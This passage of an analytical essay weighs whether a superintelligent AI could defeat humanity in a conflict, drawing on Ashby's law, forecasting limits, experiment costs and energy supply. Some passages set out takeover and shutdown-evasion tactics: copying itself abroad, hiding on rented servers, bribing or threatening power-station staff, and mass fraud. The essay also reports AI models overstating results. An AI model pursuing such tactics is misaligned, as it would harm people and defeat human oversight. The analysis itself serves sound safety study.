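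The law also limits a defender who has plenty of responses but learns of the attacks too slowly, because it can adapt its moves only to what it knows. In an exercise of Ashby's, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits a day. The enemy's movements amount to ten million bits a day, so the general hears less than 6 percent of what he would need to know. If he then dictates orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, he can send only 360,000 bits. A superintelligence could take in reports and issue orders far faster, which is probably the best support Ashby's law gives to the claim that humans would lose.

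The law is mathematical, so no new invention could overturn it. Whether it applies to a particular conflict depends on its assumptions, and the assumption about repeated outcomes often fails. If each response can produce the same result against *k* different attacks, the bound falls by log₂ *k*. With *k* = 2, the bound for the defender in the example is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 bits, so four responses could be enough to stay safe from all eight attacks. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs as much variety as whatever it controls, is false for this reason. A bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it copes with a complicated environment.

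A side with few clever moves may do well if it has one that works against almost everything. Cutting the power, for example, would stop a hacking campaign, a fraud or a blackmail attempt equally well, provided that the AI was not running anywhere else. An AI that had copied itself to many countries would have a similarly general defence, because the copies would protect it against many different ways of switching it off.

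*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) observes that what follows from Ashby's law depends largely on how we count disturbances (here, attacks). Twenty fraudulent emails with different wording could be twenty attacks or one, depending on whether the same filter catches them all. If every small difference counts, the number of possible attacks is enormous for both sides and not very informative.

Having enough responses does not guarantee success either. In one of Ashby's tables, a particular outcome does not appear anywhere, and a player who wants it is "quite helpless" however well they choose, like a chess player in a position that nobody could win. The defender also has to know which response fits which attack. Conant and Ashby later argued that a brain can regulate successfully only by forming models of its environment. Such models may matter more in a conflict than the number of responses.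 An AI could learn a great deal about people from everything they have written, while people still understand rather little of what goes on inside an AI.

### The variety of eight billion people

Ashby's law applies to both sides, since an AI trying to win would also have to deal with human moves. If each of eight billion people can do one of two things, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, or eight billion bits of variety. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) attributes to Yaneer Bar-Yam a stronger version of the law, in which an effective controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls. Under that version, humans would be unable to effectively control an AI more complex than they are, as would an AI trying to control a more complex humanity.

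Counting this way makes humanity look stronger than it is, though. In *Special Operations Forces*, Norman and Bar-Yam (2016) argue that a system needs variety at the right scale. Many parts have the most variety when they act independently, but their effects then average out at large scale. Acting together gives them a large effect but removes most of their variety. If eight billion people all do the same thing, they have one bit of variety between them. Norman and Bar-Yam compare conventional armies to muscles, which cannot eliminate a bacterium, and special forces to the immune system, which cannot catch a baseball.

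An AI with a million copies still faces the trade-off. Identical copies given the same information will tend to do the same thing, so copying adds force but little variety. To get variety, the AI must give its copies different information and tasks, let them act on their own judgment, and then coordinate them. It would presumably do this better than a government does, but how much better is unclear.

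Norman and Bar-Yam conclude that small, complex threats should be handled by people on the spot who can act without orders from the top. The same reasoning would favor giving data-centre staff the authority to disconnect a machine, since an AI could do a lot before a report reached a minister.

*From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) notes that variety has a further limit, because there may be no response that can meet a large enough force. A village cannot stop a tidal wave, however many ingenious plans it has. Ashby's table takes the available moves as given, and energy and material largely determine what those moves are.

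### Neurons and chips

Proponents of the view that an AI would plan much better than people usually start with speed. The ten-million-fold gap between processor clock speeds and neuron firing rates is misleading, because one clock tick does far less than one neuron firing. To allow for this, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that reproducing one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then reproduce a million spikes in the time a neuron takes to fire a hundred times, so the machine would still think 10,000 times faster.

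Yudkowsky and Soares present this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a forecast. Their thousand operations cover only the information a spike carries and leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no consensus on how much computation that takes, but would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand more serial steps.

The ratio can even favor the brain, depending on what is counted. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and if each could fire a hundred times a second, the brain could produce up to 8.6 trillion firings a second. That is about 4,000 times the rate of a single processor core running at two billion cycles a second. This comparison is no fairer than the other one, since a large AI runs on a great many chips, each with billions of transistors. Counting components is a poor guide to intelligence anyway. *Complexity no Bar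 to AI* lists 760 million neurons for a cat, 86 billion for a human and 267 billion for an elephant, but elephants are not three times as intelligent as humans.

A better comparison is how quickly a brain and a machine finish the same piece of thinking. Suppose a machine running at two billion cycles a second writes a hundred words a second, or one word every twenty million cycles. A person speaks two or three words a second, so the machine is about forty times as fast, which is a big lead but far less than ten million times. The quality of the words matters too, since making mistakes faster is no advantage.

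The physical case for a large lead rests on signal speed and size as well as clock speed. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at about 120 metres a second and take a little over a millisecond to cross a human brain. In that time, light travels more than 300 kilometres, so signals could cross a machine the size of a small country about as quickly as they cross a brain. The skull also limits how large a human brain can grow, whereas a company can build another hall of computers, although the electricity needed is a separate constraint.

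People and computers also differ in memory. Most people can repeat only three to seven digits backwards. Someone working on a plan with ten thousand parts has to write it down and read it a little at a time, and will often miss a conflict between page 12 and page 900. A computer can store the whole plan exactly and check every part against every other, which is about fifty million pairs. A person checking one pair a second without sleep would need more than a year and a half.

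Copying may be an AI's largest advantage. *Complexity no Bar to AI* estimates that producing a world-champion Go player takes a pool of millions of children and at least fifteen years of training. A company that has trained one Go program of that strength can install it on a second computer immediately. The same is true of any other skill an AI acquires, whereas a surgeon can explain an operation to a student but cannot transfer her twenty years of practice. Because copies start with the same weights, engineers can also train them on different material and merge the resulting changes, so the copies share what they learn.

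Copies inherit the same mistakes, so a human opponent who can exploit a mistake in one copy can probably exploit it in all of them. A superintelligence might notice this problem and deliberately make its copies different, but sharing between them would then be harder. The number of copies depends on how many chips the AI can use.

### A thousand times faster

A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human one would get almost seventeen minutes of thinking out of every second. The table gives rough durations for some human actions and shows how long each would seem to such a mind.

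| What humans do | Time by the clock | Thinking time for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a fault and cut the power | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Return a phone call | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| Grow cells in a laboratory overnight | 12 hours | 16 months |
| Call an emergency meeting of ministers | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| Build a chip factory | 3 years | 3,000 years |

An opponent with nearly three years to prepare for each day of meetings would be formidable. It could draft a reply to every decision the ministers might make and have the right one ready when they announced it. But the cells would still take all night to grow. The seventeen hours would also be of limited use to an AI that couldn't affect anything outside its own building when someone was already on the way to switch it off.

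Speed matters most on problems where each step depends on the one before. If such a problem takes one person 500 days, the fast mind finishes it in half a day. A thousand people of equal ability would still take 500 days, because they could not divide the work. If they could divide it perfectly, they would also finish in half a day.

A single AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human does a thousand days of thinking each day, while a hundred thousand scientists working in parallel do a hundred thousand. To get ahead of them on work that can be split up, the AI would need many copies, better thinking or both, so proponents do not rely on speed alone.

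### Specialists and institutions

One objection is that a general mind must give up something to be general. In computer science, for example, a method that can sort anything by comparing items two at a time needs on the order of *n* log *n* steps to sort *n* items, while a method designed only for numbers of a known size can do it in about *n*. If this holds more widely, a superintelligence could be good at everything and still lose to a specialised tool at each task. Humans have many such tools, from chess engines to virus scanners.

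The usual reply is that a general mind can use specialised tools. Humans are worse at arithmetic than pocket calculators, but this doesn't make them vulnerable to calculators, because they can use them. An AI that needed to sort numbers could run the faster specialised program, or write one if none existed. Human help may not add much to such tools. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by 2018 teams of a human and a Go program were no stronger than the program alone.

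This reply works well for software but less well for tools that humans can keep to themselves, such as secret data, a network of radar stations or the only machines that make a certain part. An AI would have to steal those, rebuild them or do without. Humans would therefore have some advantages that a superintelligence could not immediately cancel by thinking alone, though the objection does not show that it would think badly.

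A more serious objection is that humanity already thinks collectively. Boeing and its suppliers together know how to build an airliner from raw materials, though no living person does. States and large companies hold far more knowledge than any one member, outlast a human lifetime and correct some of their own errors. *Complexity no Bar to AI* attributes a version of this objection to the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that corporations are in some sense cleverer than individuals but have not caused a runaway growth in intelligence.

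Proponents can reply that information moves slowly through an institution. Its members communicate by speaking and writing, and each reads only a small part of what the others know. Norman and Bar-Yam note that details drop out as information rises through a hierarchy, including details that people further down need for local decisions. Ashby concluded from his law that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was "just 1 man-power, and no more", because one man can take in and decide only so much. He added that this would have to be tested in the future. A superintelligence leading an organisation of its own copies could take in vastly more, and could send them a whole line of reasoning instead of a one-page summary.

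Institutions are probably weakest when they have to agree on what is happening before they can respond, and a fast opponent keeps changing its methods. They do better when the response is already in place, or when many people can act separately. Their members' different interests also slow them down, but make it harder to fool everyone in the same way. An organisation of copies of the AI would have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, unless the AI deliberately built in some disagreement. So the AI's lead over institutions should be smaller than its lead over individuals, and smallest where people have prepared, but nothing about institutions suggests it would be zero.

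## What more thinking cannot supply

People can do almost as well as possible at a task because it is easy, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no mind could do much better, as with guessing coin tosses. A superintelligence would have almost no advantage at either kind of task. If a conflict depended mostly on tasks like guessing coin tosses, a large lead in pattern complexity would help much less than its size suggests.

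### The forecast horizon

A system is *chaotic* if small errors in what a forecaster knows about it grow exponentially. An initial error *δ* grows to about *δ* · exp(*λt*) after a time *t*, where *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *Δ*, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives the forecast horizon:

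*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of days, however good the measurement was before. Suppose errors double every two days, so that *λ* = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A measurement a thousand times as accurate then adds (ln 1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days, and adding another 20 days requires a further thousandfold improvement.

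Jeffrey Heninger uses pinball to explain what this means for AI in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), a page for the research group AI Impacts. He calculates that each time the ball hits a disk, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. A thousandfold better measurement would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, and it is hard to see what it would mean to locate a steel ball to within a thousandth of an atom's width.

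The real atmosphere is harder to forecast than the formula suggests, because errors in small patterns grow faster than errors in large ones. According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024), errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double about every three days, errors in its clouds double sooner, and errors in the eddies below the clouds sooner still. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat each box as uniform. In Palmer's example, a model forecasts well for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes adds three and a half days, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before. Ten halvings make the boxes about a thousand times smaller but extend the forecast by just under seven days rather than 20, and even infinitely small boxes would not extend it past 14 days in total.

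Simulations support a limit of roughly this size. Zhang and Emanuel (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, put the useful range of current forecasts at around ten days and found that a tenfold cut in the error in initial conditions would extend it by up to five days.

Theorists have badly underestimated forecasting before, though. By one estimate, predicting the weather purely from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records, yet AI models now do it well with about 40. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this success to training data that leave out small, fast patterns. The models learn the average effect of those patterns on the large ones without taking on their rapid error growth. In a test of one family of models, the version that forecast in one-day steps was useful for 9.3 days, while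 the version that used one-hour steps was useful for only 2.0. A superintelligence might likewise predict the broad course of a conflict without following every detail. But AI weather models struggle with extremes unlike anything in their records, and a first war between humans and a machine would be similarly unprecedented.

The two-week limit may be too low. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) searched for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts of past weather. Forecasts from those conditions kept some skill for more than 30 days. Part of the gain came from correcting errors specific to one model, since a different model improved by only 21 percent at best when it used the same conditions. The search required knowing how the weather turned out, and nobody has yet found such conditions in time to make a real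 forecast.

### A measured gain in hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasting is a good measure of how much AI has improved prediction. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model whose three-day cyclone forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind equates that extra day with about a decade of ordinary progress in meteorology. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that in the 2026 season through 6 September, the model's five-day forecasts of where storms would go beat the official ones by experts at the US National Hurricane Center by as much as 30 percent. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the center's.

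An extra day of warning is valuable to people who have to evacuate a city, but it is a limited gain. If forecast errors double every two days, gaining one day requires cutting the initial error by 29 percent, and gaining a week requires cutting it elevenfold. A far better forecaster than today's would presumably gain more days, but the accuracy required would rise steeply with each one.

Human forecasters still have some advantages. The model's track for Hurricane Lowell jumped around before settling, while the official forecast moved steadily in the right direction. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center, interviewed for eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), added that the algorithm does not use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out a storm's current structure. A future AI could read those data, but somebody would still have to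 fly the aircraft that collect them. Google DeepMind has also published the model's code and weights, so in a conflict humans could use the same forecasts as the AI.

### Long-range strategy

Large numbers of people reacting to one another make the distant future hard to predict, though nobody has measured how quickly errors in forecasts of wars or elections double. Barak and Edelman base a case against AI takeover on this difficulty in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They accept that AI could far surpass humans at processing information, but they think this advantage would be large only over short periods. As the period lengthened, it would shrink until even the best forecaster did no better than someone with a few rules of thumb. They therefore expect little benefit from elaborate plans with a prepared answer to every possible reaction, which they call "three-dimensional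 chess".

Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. The human-led firm can use AI for any work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. The firms differ only in who sets the long-term strategy, and Barak and Edelman expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage in that. By the same reasoning, a hostile superintelligence would face humanity equipped with very capable AI tools, provided that the tools worked for their owners.

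Barak and Edelman's main data come from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Mayors had scored about 0.6 above, and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85 above, although those executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If leadership depended mainly on quick thinking, companies would presumably choose leaders from the top 0.1 percent of scores.

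This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the groups of people compared differ by less than one standard deviation and a superintelligence would be far outside the human range. Boards and voters also choose leaders for their contacts, ambition and trustworthiness. A reader of the essay added the familiar point that an AI needs only one strategy that works.

AI Impacts thinks the argument is promising but should account for how chaotic a task is as well as how long it takes. This correction is important because a fistfight becomes unpredictable within seconds, while engineers can plan a dam ten years ahead. An AI could look for long plans made of predictable steps, such as saving money or copying itself onto more computers, and depend as little as possible on how governments react.

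Barak and Edelman also doubt that an AI could easily learn long-range strategy by trial and error. If each step carries a 1 percent risk of a dead end, 37 percent of attempts get through 100 steps, but fewer than 1 percent get through 500. A chess program can repeatedly return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can rerun a war to test a different strategy.

### Data, hard problems and experiments

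A natural response to these limits is that a superintelligence could make itself smarter until they no longer mattered. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an AI could not get very far by rewriting its own code. He treats prediction as Bayesian inference, in which an agent gives each hypothesis a starting probability, its *prior*, and then updates these probabilities as data come in. Four things determine how well it predicts:

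- *Accuracy.* No calculation can be better than perfect.
- *Speed.* The hardware sets a maximum.
- *The prior.* This is what the agent believes before it has learned anything, so it has no intelligent way to improve it without data.
- *Data.* There is no fixed limit, but the agent has to get data from the world outside.

Bostrom suggested that an AI that used its growing intelligence to improve itself could grow exponentially more intelligent. Benthall shows that if each improvement also becomes harder in proportion to the intelligence already gained, growth settles to a steady rate. He concedes that this does not decisively rule out an intelligence explosion, because the limits on accuracy and speed might be far above anything humans can do, and an AI with money could buy more hardware and data.

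Recent evidence gives some support to the other side. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a study by the evaluation group METR of AI research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR found in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic's AI had a company's staff, chips and data to work with. Benthall's argument applies best to an AI cut off from such resources, as one might be early in a conflict. Even a very intelligent AI would have to get information about its opponents' plans from outside, and the opponents could withhold that information or send false reports.

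Some problems are also too hard for any computer to solve by brute force. A round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and a computer that checks a billion a second would need almost two years to find the shortest by trying them all. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only 22 cities in a similar time. Naam applies the same idea to self-improvement. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

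In practice, people rarely need a perfect answer. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. It also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not solutions to every hard problem.

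Computational hardness helps a defender most where people have designed a problem to be hard, as with encryption. Even then, an attacker can read encrypted messages without breaking the cipher. The US National Security Agency has done so by stealing keys, tampering with computers during shipping and tapping cables. These methods require access, which the agency gained through submarines, court orders and cooperative telephone companies.

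Experiments set a different kind of limit, because each takes time and yields limited information. Suppose one of about a million possible designs for a drug works, and each test takes 12 hours. Testing the designs one at a time would take about 500,000 tests on average, or almost 700 years. An ideal experimenter might find a way to rule out half the remaining designs with every test and finish in 20 tests, or ten days. No amount of intelligence could guarantee success with fewer than 20 yes-or-no tests, because 19 tests can distinguish between at most 2¹⁹ designs, or about 524,000.

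The ideal experimenter still has two ways to finish sooner. It could design tests with many possible results, in which case two tests with a thousand possible results each would be enough. It could also run all 20 yes-or-no tests at once, if none depended on the result of another, and finish in 12 hours. Better thinking could therefore cut centuries from a badly run search but still not remove those last 12 hours. Building a factory to make the drug would take even longer.

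Current AI systems are far from ideal at learning from experience. The research group Epoch AI had several models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex card game, up to 30 times each. It encouraged them to take notes and told them that only the last fifth of their games would count, but they showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert human's score. Newer models can still play much better than older ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling at another strategy game, *Slay the Spire*, to winning over 90 percent of their games at the basic difficulty. During a conflict, however, an AI would have to learn from its opponents' moves as they made them, or find the time and chips to train a successor.

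### Steering what nobody can predict

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning. If planning required predicting chaotic systems, humans could not plan either, yet they build cities and fly to the moon by finding the parts of the world that are regular. The question is then whether humans have already found most of the useful regularities, and there seems to be no good reason to think they have. The past few centuries of science suggest that a great many were left to find.

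A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* on the forum LessWrong made a related objection, that an unpredictable ball does not show a limit on the player's skill. Good players try to bring the ball back to the flippers, where they can aim it again, rather than calculate twelve bounces ahead.

The mathematician John von Neumann expected people to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough holds it upright. In some ways chaos makes control easier, because a small push at the right moment can have a large effect later.

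Controlling a system requires observing it continuously, being able to act on it, and correcting errors faster than they grow. An AI that loses contact with a factory or a group of hired people can no longer steer them. Control is also much harder when someone resists. Humans could disconnect the AI's cameras or make some of their decisions at random. If a guard rolls dice to choose when to patrol, no mind can learn more than the odds of each patrol time unless it can see the dice.

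An AI could also choose plans that work whatever happens. A general who cannot know whether it will rain can bring vehicles that work in mud. Such plans usually require more resources, including reserves and equipment that may never be used. Software is the main exception, since making a spare copy takes few resources as long as there are spare chips to run it on. Steering and robust plans weaken the argument from chaos, but they make the AI more dependent on energy and material.

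People might be hard to predict too. Single neurons can behave chaotically, and if whole brains do as well, no AI could foresee exactly what a person will do next month, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. But this would offer little protection against ordinary fraud, since human swindlers succeed without such forecasts, and an AI could approach thousands of people and continue with the ones who responded.

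Every limit in this section also applies to humans. They could not predict the AI's moves far ahead, and they would have fewer good rules of thumb for hard problems. When neither side can predict far ahead, the side that notices and reacts to surprises sooner has an advantage, and that would often be the AI. Chaos therefore reduces the value of foresight more than the value of speed. It helps humans most when they can do something simple that works without a forecast, such as cutting the power to a single building.

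### Cheap checks, costly checks and war

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for more than 150 years, so this is strong evidence that an AI can help find deep results that people had not found on their own.

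In October 2026, Epoch AI published much weaker results for machine learning research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempt achieved 15 percent of the published technique's gain. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

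In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing, and had the researchers who wrote the papers judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the proof until near the end, while the research agents in these tests worked alone, and the models were different. But the time and money needed to check an idea probably explain much of the difference in results. Lean rejects a false step quickly and at little expense, and a failed attempt does no harm, so an AI can try an enormous number of ideas. Machine learning experiments also produce scores, but each experiment takes time and money, and someone has to judge which ones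 are worth running. In open-ended research, it may not even be clear what counts as a good answer.

Feedback in war is even less like Lean's automatic check of a proof. Commanders get few attempts, often learn the results late, and face an enemy who tries to mislead them about what happened. A failed attempt can also warn the other side. This would limit how quickly an AI could improve by fighting wars. It could practise in simulations, but their rules would have to come from wars between humans.

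The contrast between war and mathematics suggests that an AI's lead over humans would be smaller in war, but not that it would disappear. Human commanders also get few attempts. The failures of 2026 may show only what current systems do badly, since a superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at open-ended research.

The lead would also vary within a conflict. An AI could test a break-in thousands of times on its own copy of a company's software before attacking the real system. It could test a fraudulent message on a few hundred people and see within hours which wording worked. But it could not find out how several governments would respond to a widespread blackout without causing one, and by then the governments would know they had an enemy.

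Defenders can use easy checks too. Barak and Edelman suggest that people could use AI tools to greatly increase the amount of software that has a mathematical proof of its security. A simple program can check such a proof, so humans could safely use it even if they distrusted the AI that found it. No similar check exists for strategic advice, so people with an AI adviser in a war would have to trust its judgment or act on their own.

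## Energy: who commands it now and how that could change

Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis with electricity that people generated and could have cut off at any moment. It used this energy but did not control it, because a system controls its energy only if the other side in a conflict cannot cut the supply.

Heavy energy use can be a weakness if an enemy can cut off the supply, as the Allies did to Japan in the Second World War. Japan's ships and aircraft burned oil that came largely by sea, and the Allies blockaded the sea routes. According to *Oil and Military Effectiveness*, a study of oil as a means of coercion, the resulting shortage influenced both when and how Japan surrendered. Countries without their own oil had adopted oil-fuelled weapons anyway, because coal could no longer compete. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Oil Security and Conventional War* (2013) also notes that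 oil shortages severely weakened armed forces in past wars.

A side can control energy that it does not own. An AI might keep its power on by hiding, by paying the people who run the power station, or by threatening harm if they switch it off. This control lasts only as long as the secret, the money or the threat does. For example, an AI hidden on a rented server controls a few hundred watts until someone notices it.

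### Why energy might decide a conflict

In 1922 Alfred Lotka, a founder of mathematical ecology, argued that natural selection favours organisms that are good at gathering energy. The reasoning, set out in Bettencourt's *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, is that every organism needs available energy from its surroundings, and those that harvest more can sustain more of their kind. Lotka concluded that selection tends to maximise the flow of energy through living things, "so far as compatible with the constraints". Later writers called this the *maximum power principle*. *What did Lotka really say?* stresses that he meant energy that can do work, which excludes most of the heat in a lukewarm ocean.

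Bettencourt thinks the principle must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Physics guarantees that organisms need energy, but how much an organism gains by gathering more depends on the constraints. The principle also concerns populations over many generations, so it fits Landry's theory of slow displacement better than it fits a war. A virus harvests no energy of its own and can still kill an elephant. In a passage reproduced in neoscenes' *natural selection*, Lotka says the advantage goes to organisms that direct energy towards preserving their species. A data centre that uses its electricity to answer customers' questions is not directing that energy towards preserving an AI.

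The anthropologist Leslie White applied a similar idea to societies. According to his 1943 law, which *Energy in World History* quotes, a culture develops in proportion to the energy it puts to work per person each year, "other things being equal", but other things would be very unequal in a conflict with a superintelligence. *Culture and Energy Usage*, an encyclopedia article, adds that causality is a problem for such theories, because it is unclear how far a society can change its energy use and what effect that would have. If better ideas bring more energy, rather than the reverse, White's pattern is mostly evidence that ideas can be converted into energy.

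In *Social Development* (2010), the historian Ian Morris scores Eastern and Western societies since 14,000 BCE on energy capture, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. He calls energy capture the foundation of the rest. An adult needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day to live, or about 97 watts, while an American in 2000 used about 230,000 kilocalories a day, or 11 kilowatts. Morris holds that societies need the extra energy for housing, clothing and extending their power over others.

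But Morris also gives a good reason not to judge military strength by energy alone. Over the twentieth century, energy capture per person only doubled, while war-making capacity rose fifty-fold and information technology eighty-fold. World population grew about fourfold, so total energy use rose perhaps eight or ten times, which still leaves most of the military gain to be explained by better weapons and organisation. Oil use in the First World War supports the same conclusion. In the final offensive of 1918, the Allies used 12,000 barrels a day, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Energy*. That averages about 850 megawatts, and a single large AI data centre can now draw a comparable amount.

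In *Developing Scales of Development*, a review of Morris's work, Currie (2014) found that energy capture generally makes up 75 percent or more of the total score on Morris's index, although Morris meant to weight the four traits equally. The index therefore can't provide independent evidence that energy matters most. Currie also doubts that a single scale can test general theories of how societies change. Morris's figures do support the modest claim that a side with very little energy has few ways to exert force.

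The Kardashev scale gives no support to a claim about winning. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964, in a five-page paper about sending information between civilisations. His Type I used about as much energy as humanity did then, roughly 4 terawatts. Type II used the whole output of its star and Type III that of its galaxy. Valentin Ivanov, an astronomer who has built on the scale, says in *The Kardashev scale* that he is "almost tempted" to call these comparisons a publicity stunt. Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous, with *P* in watts:

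*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

Humanity uses 20 terawatts of power, which gives it a score of about 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. Each whole step on the scale means ten billion times as much power. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, nearly 9,000 times what people use. Collecting it would require machines, and the scale doesn't measure who would own them.

### The accounts for 2025

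The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. That was about 1.7 percent of world electricity use, which the IEA puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

Estimates of humanity's total energy use vary with the method of counting. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts it at just over 600 exajoules a year, or 19 terawatts. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports the IEA's estimate as 655 exajoules a year, or nearly 21 terawatts.

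| | Average power |
|---|---|
| Data centres | 55 GW |
| All human brains, at 20 watts each | 164 GW |
| All human bodies, at 97 watts each | 800 GW |
| World electricity use | 3,300 GW |
| All human energy use | about 20,000 GW |

Data centres therefore use about 0.3 percent of the energy humanity uses. The share would be somewhat larger if it included the energy that power stations lose as waste heat, and smaller if it left out the many servers that handle banking, email and films instead of AI.

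Human brains still use three times as much power as all the world's data centres. Humanity's advantage in energy comes mainly from its machines, though. People use about 25 times as much energy outside their bodies as inside, mostly in engines, furnaces and heating systems. Whoever operates those machines controls that energy, so a superintelligence could in principle take control of most of the energy people now use.

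### How little energy thinking needs

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the computer to release at least this much heat in exchange:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. One watt is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second.

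Present chips are far from this limit. A good AI chip uses very roughly 10⁻¹² joules for one arithmetic operation, about 350 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. An operation involves many bits, but even if it had to erase a thousand of them, energy efficiency could still improve 350,000-fold. Engineers may never get close, since fast and reliable switching takes more than the minimum energy. The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that erased nothing could go below it, although nobody has built a practical one.

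The brain is better evidence of what is achievable, because it already exists and runs on 20 watts. If machines could match a human mind at that power, the 55 gigawatts that data centres now draw would run about 2.75 billion such machines. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. People have responded by giving AI harder tasks, such as generating video or running an agent, which can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text query.

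An AI could therefore build a very large lead in pattern complexity without using any more energy than data centres use today. But better chips would do little to reduce the energy needed for the rest of a war effort. Melting a tonne of scrap steel, for example, takes close to 400 kilowatt-hours, no matter how good the furnace's software is.

### From 55 gigawatts to 20 terawatts

For data centres to draw as much power as humanity now uses for everything, their consumption would have to grow about 364-fold, or 8.5 doublings (log₂(20,000/55)). The IEA projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, which implies a doubling every 5.2 years. At that pace, the growth would take 44 years. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency's newer *World Energy Outlook* raises the projection to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, which shortens the time needed only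 to 41 years. Human energy use would meanwhile keep growing, which would lengthen it again.

Data centres built for AI are growing faster. The IEA expects their consumption to triple by 2030. If consumption at all data centres grew at that rate, it would reach 20 terawatts in 27 years. Consumption at AI sites rose 50 percent in 2025, and at that rate all data centres would reach 20 terawatts in less than 15 years. If their consumption doubled every year, it would take eight and a half years.

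Doubling data centres' electricity supply every year would soon take more than the annual growth of the whole electricity system. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), solar generation rose by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025, the largest one-year increase for any source outside recoveries from a crisis. This increase averages 68 gigawatts, more than all data centres use, and it covered around 70 percent of the growth in electricity generation. Doubling data centres' supply once would take more than half of a year's growth in generation, and doubling it again the next year would take more than all of it. Going from 10 to 20 terawatts in one year would take almost 150 times solar's 2025 increase.

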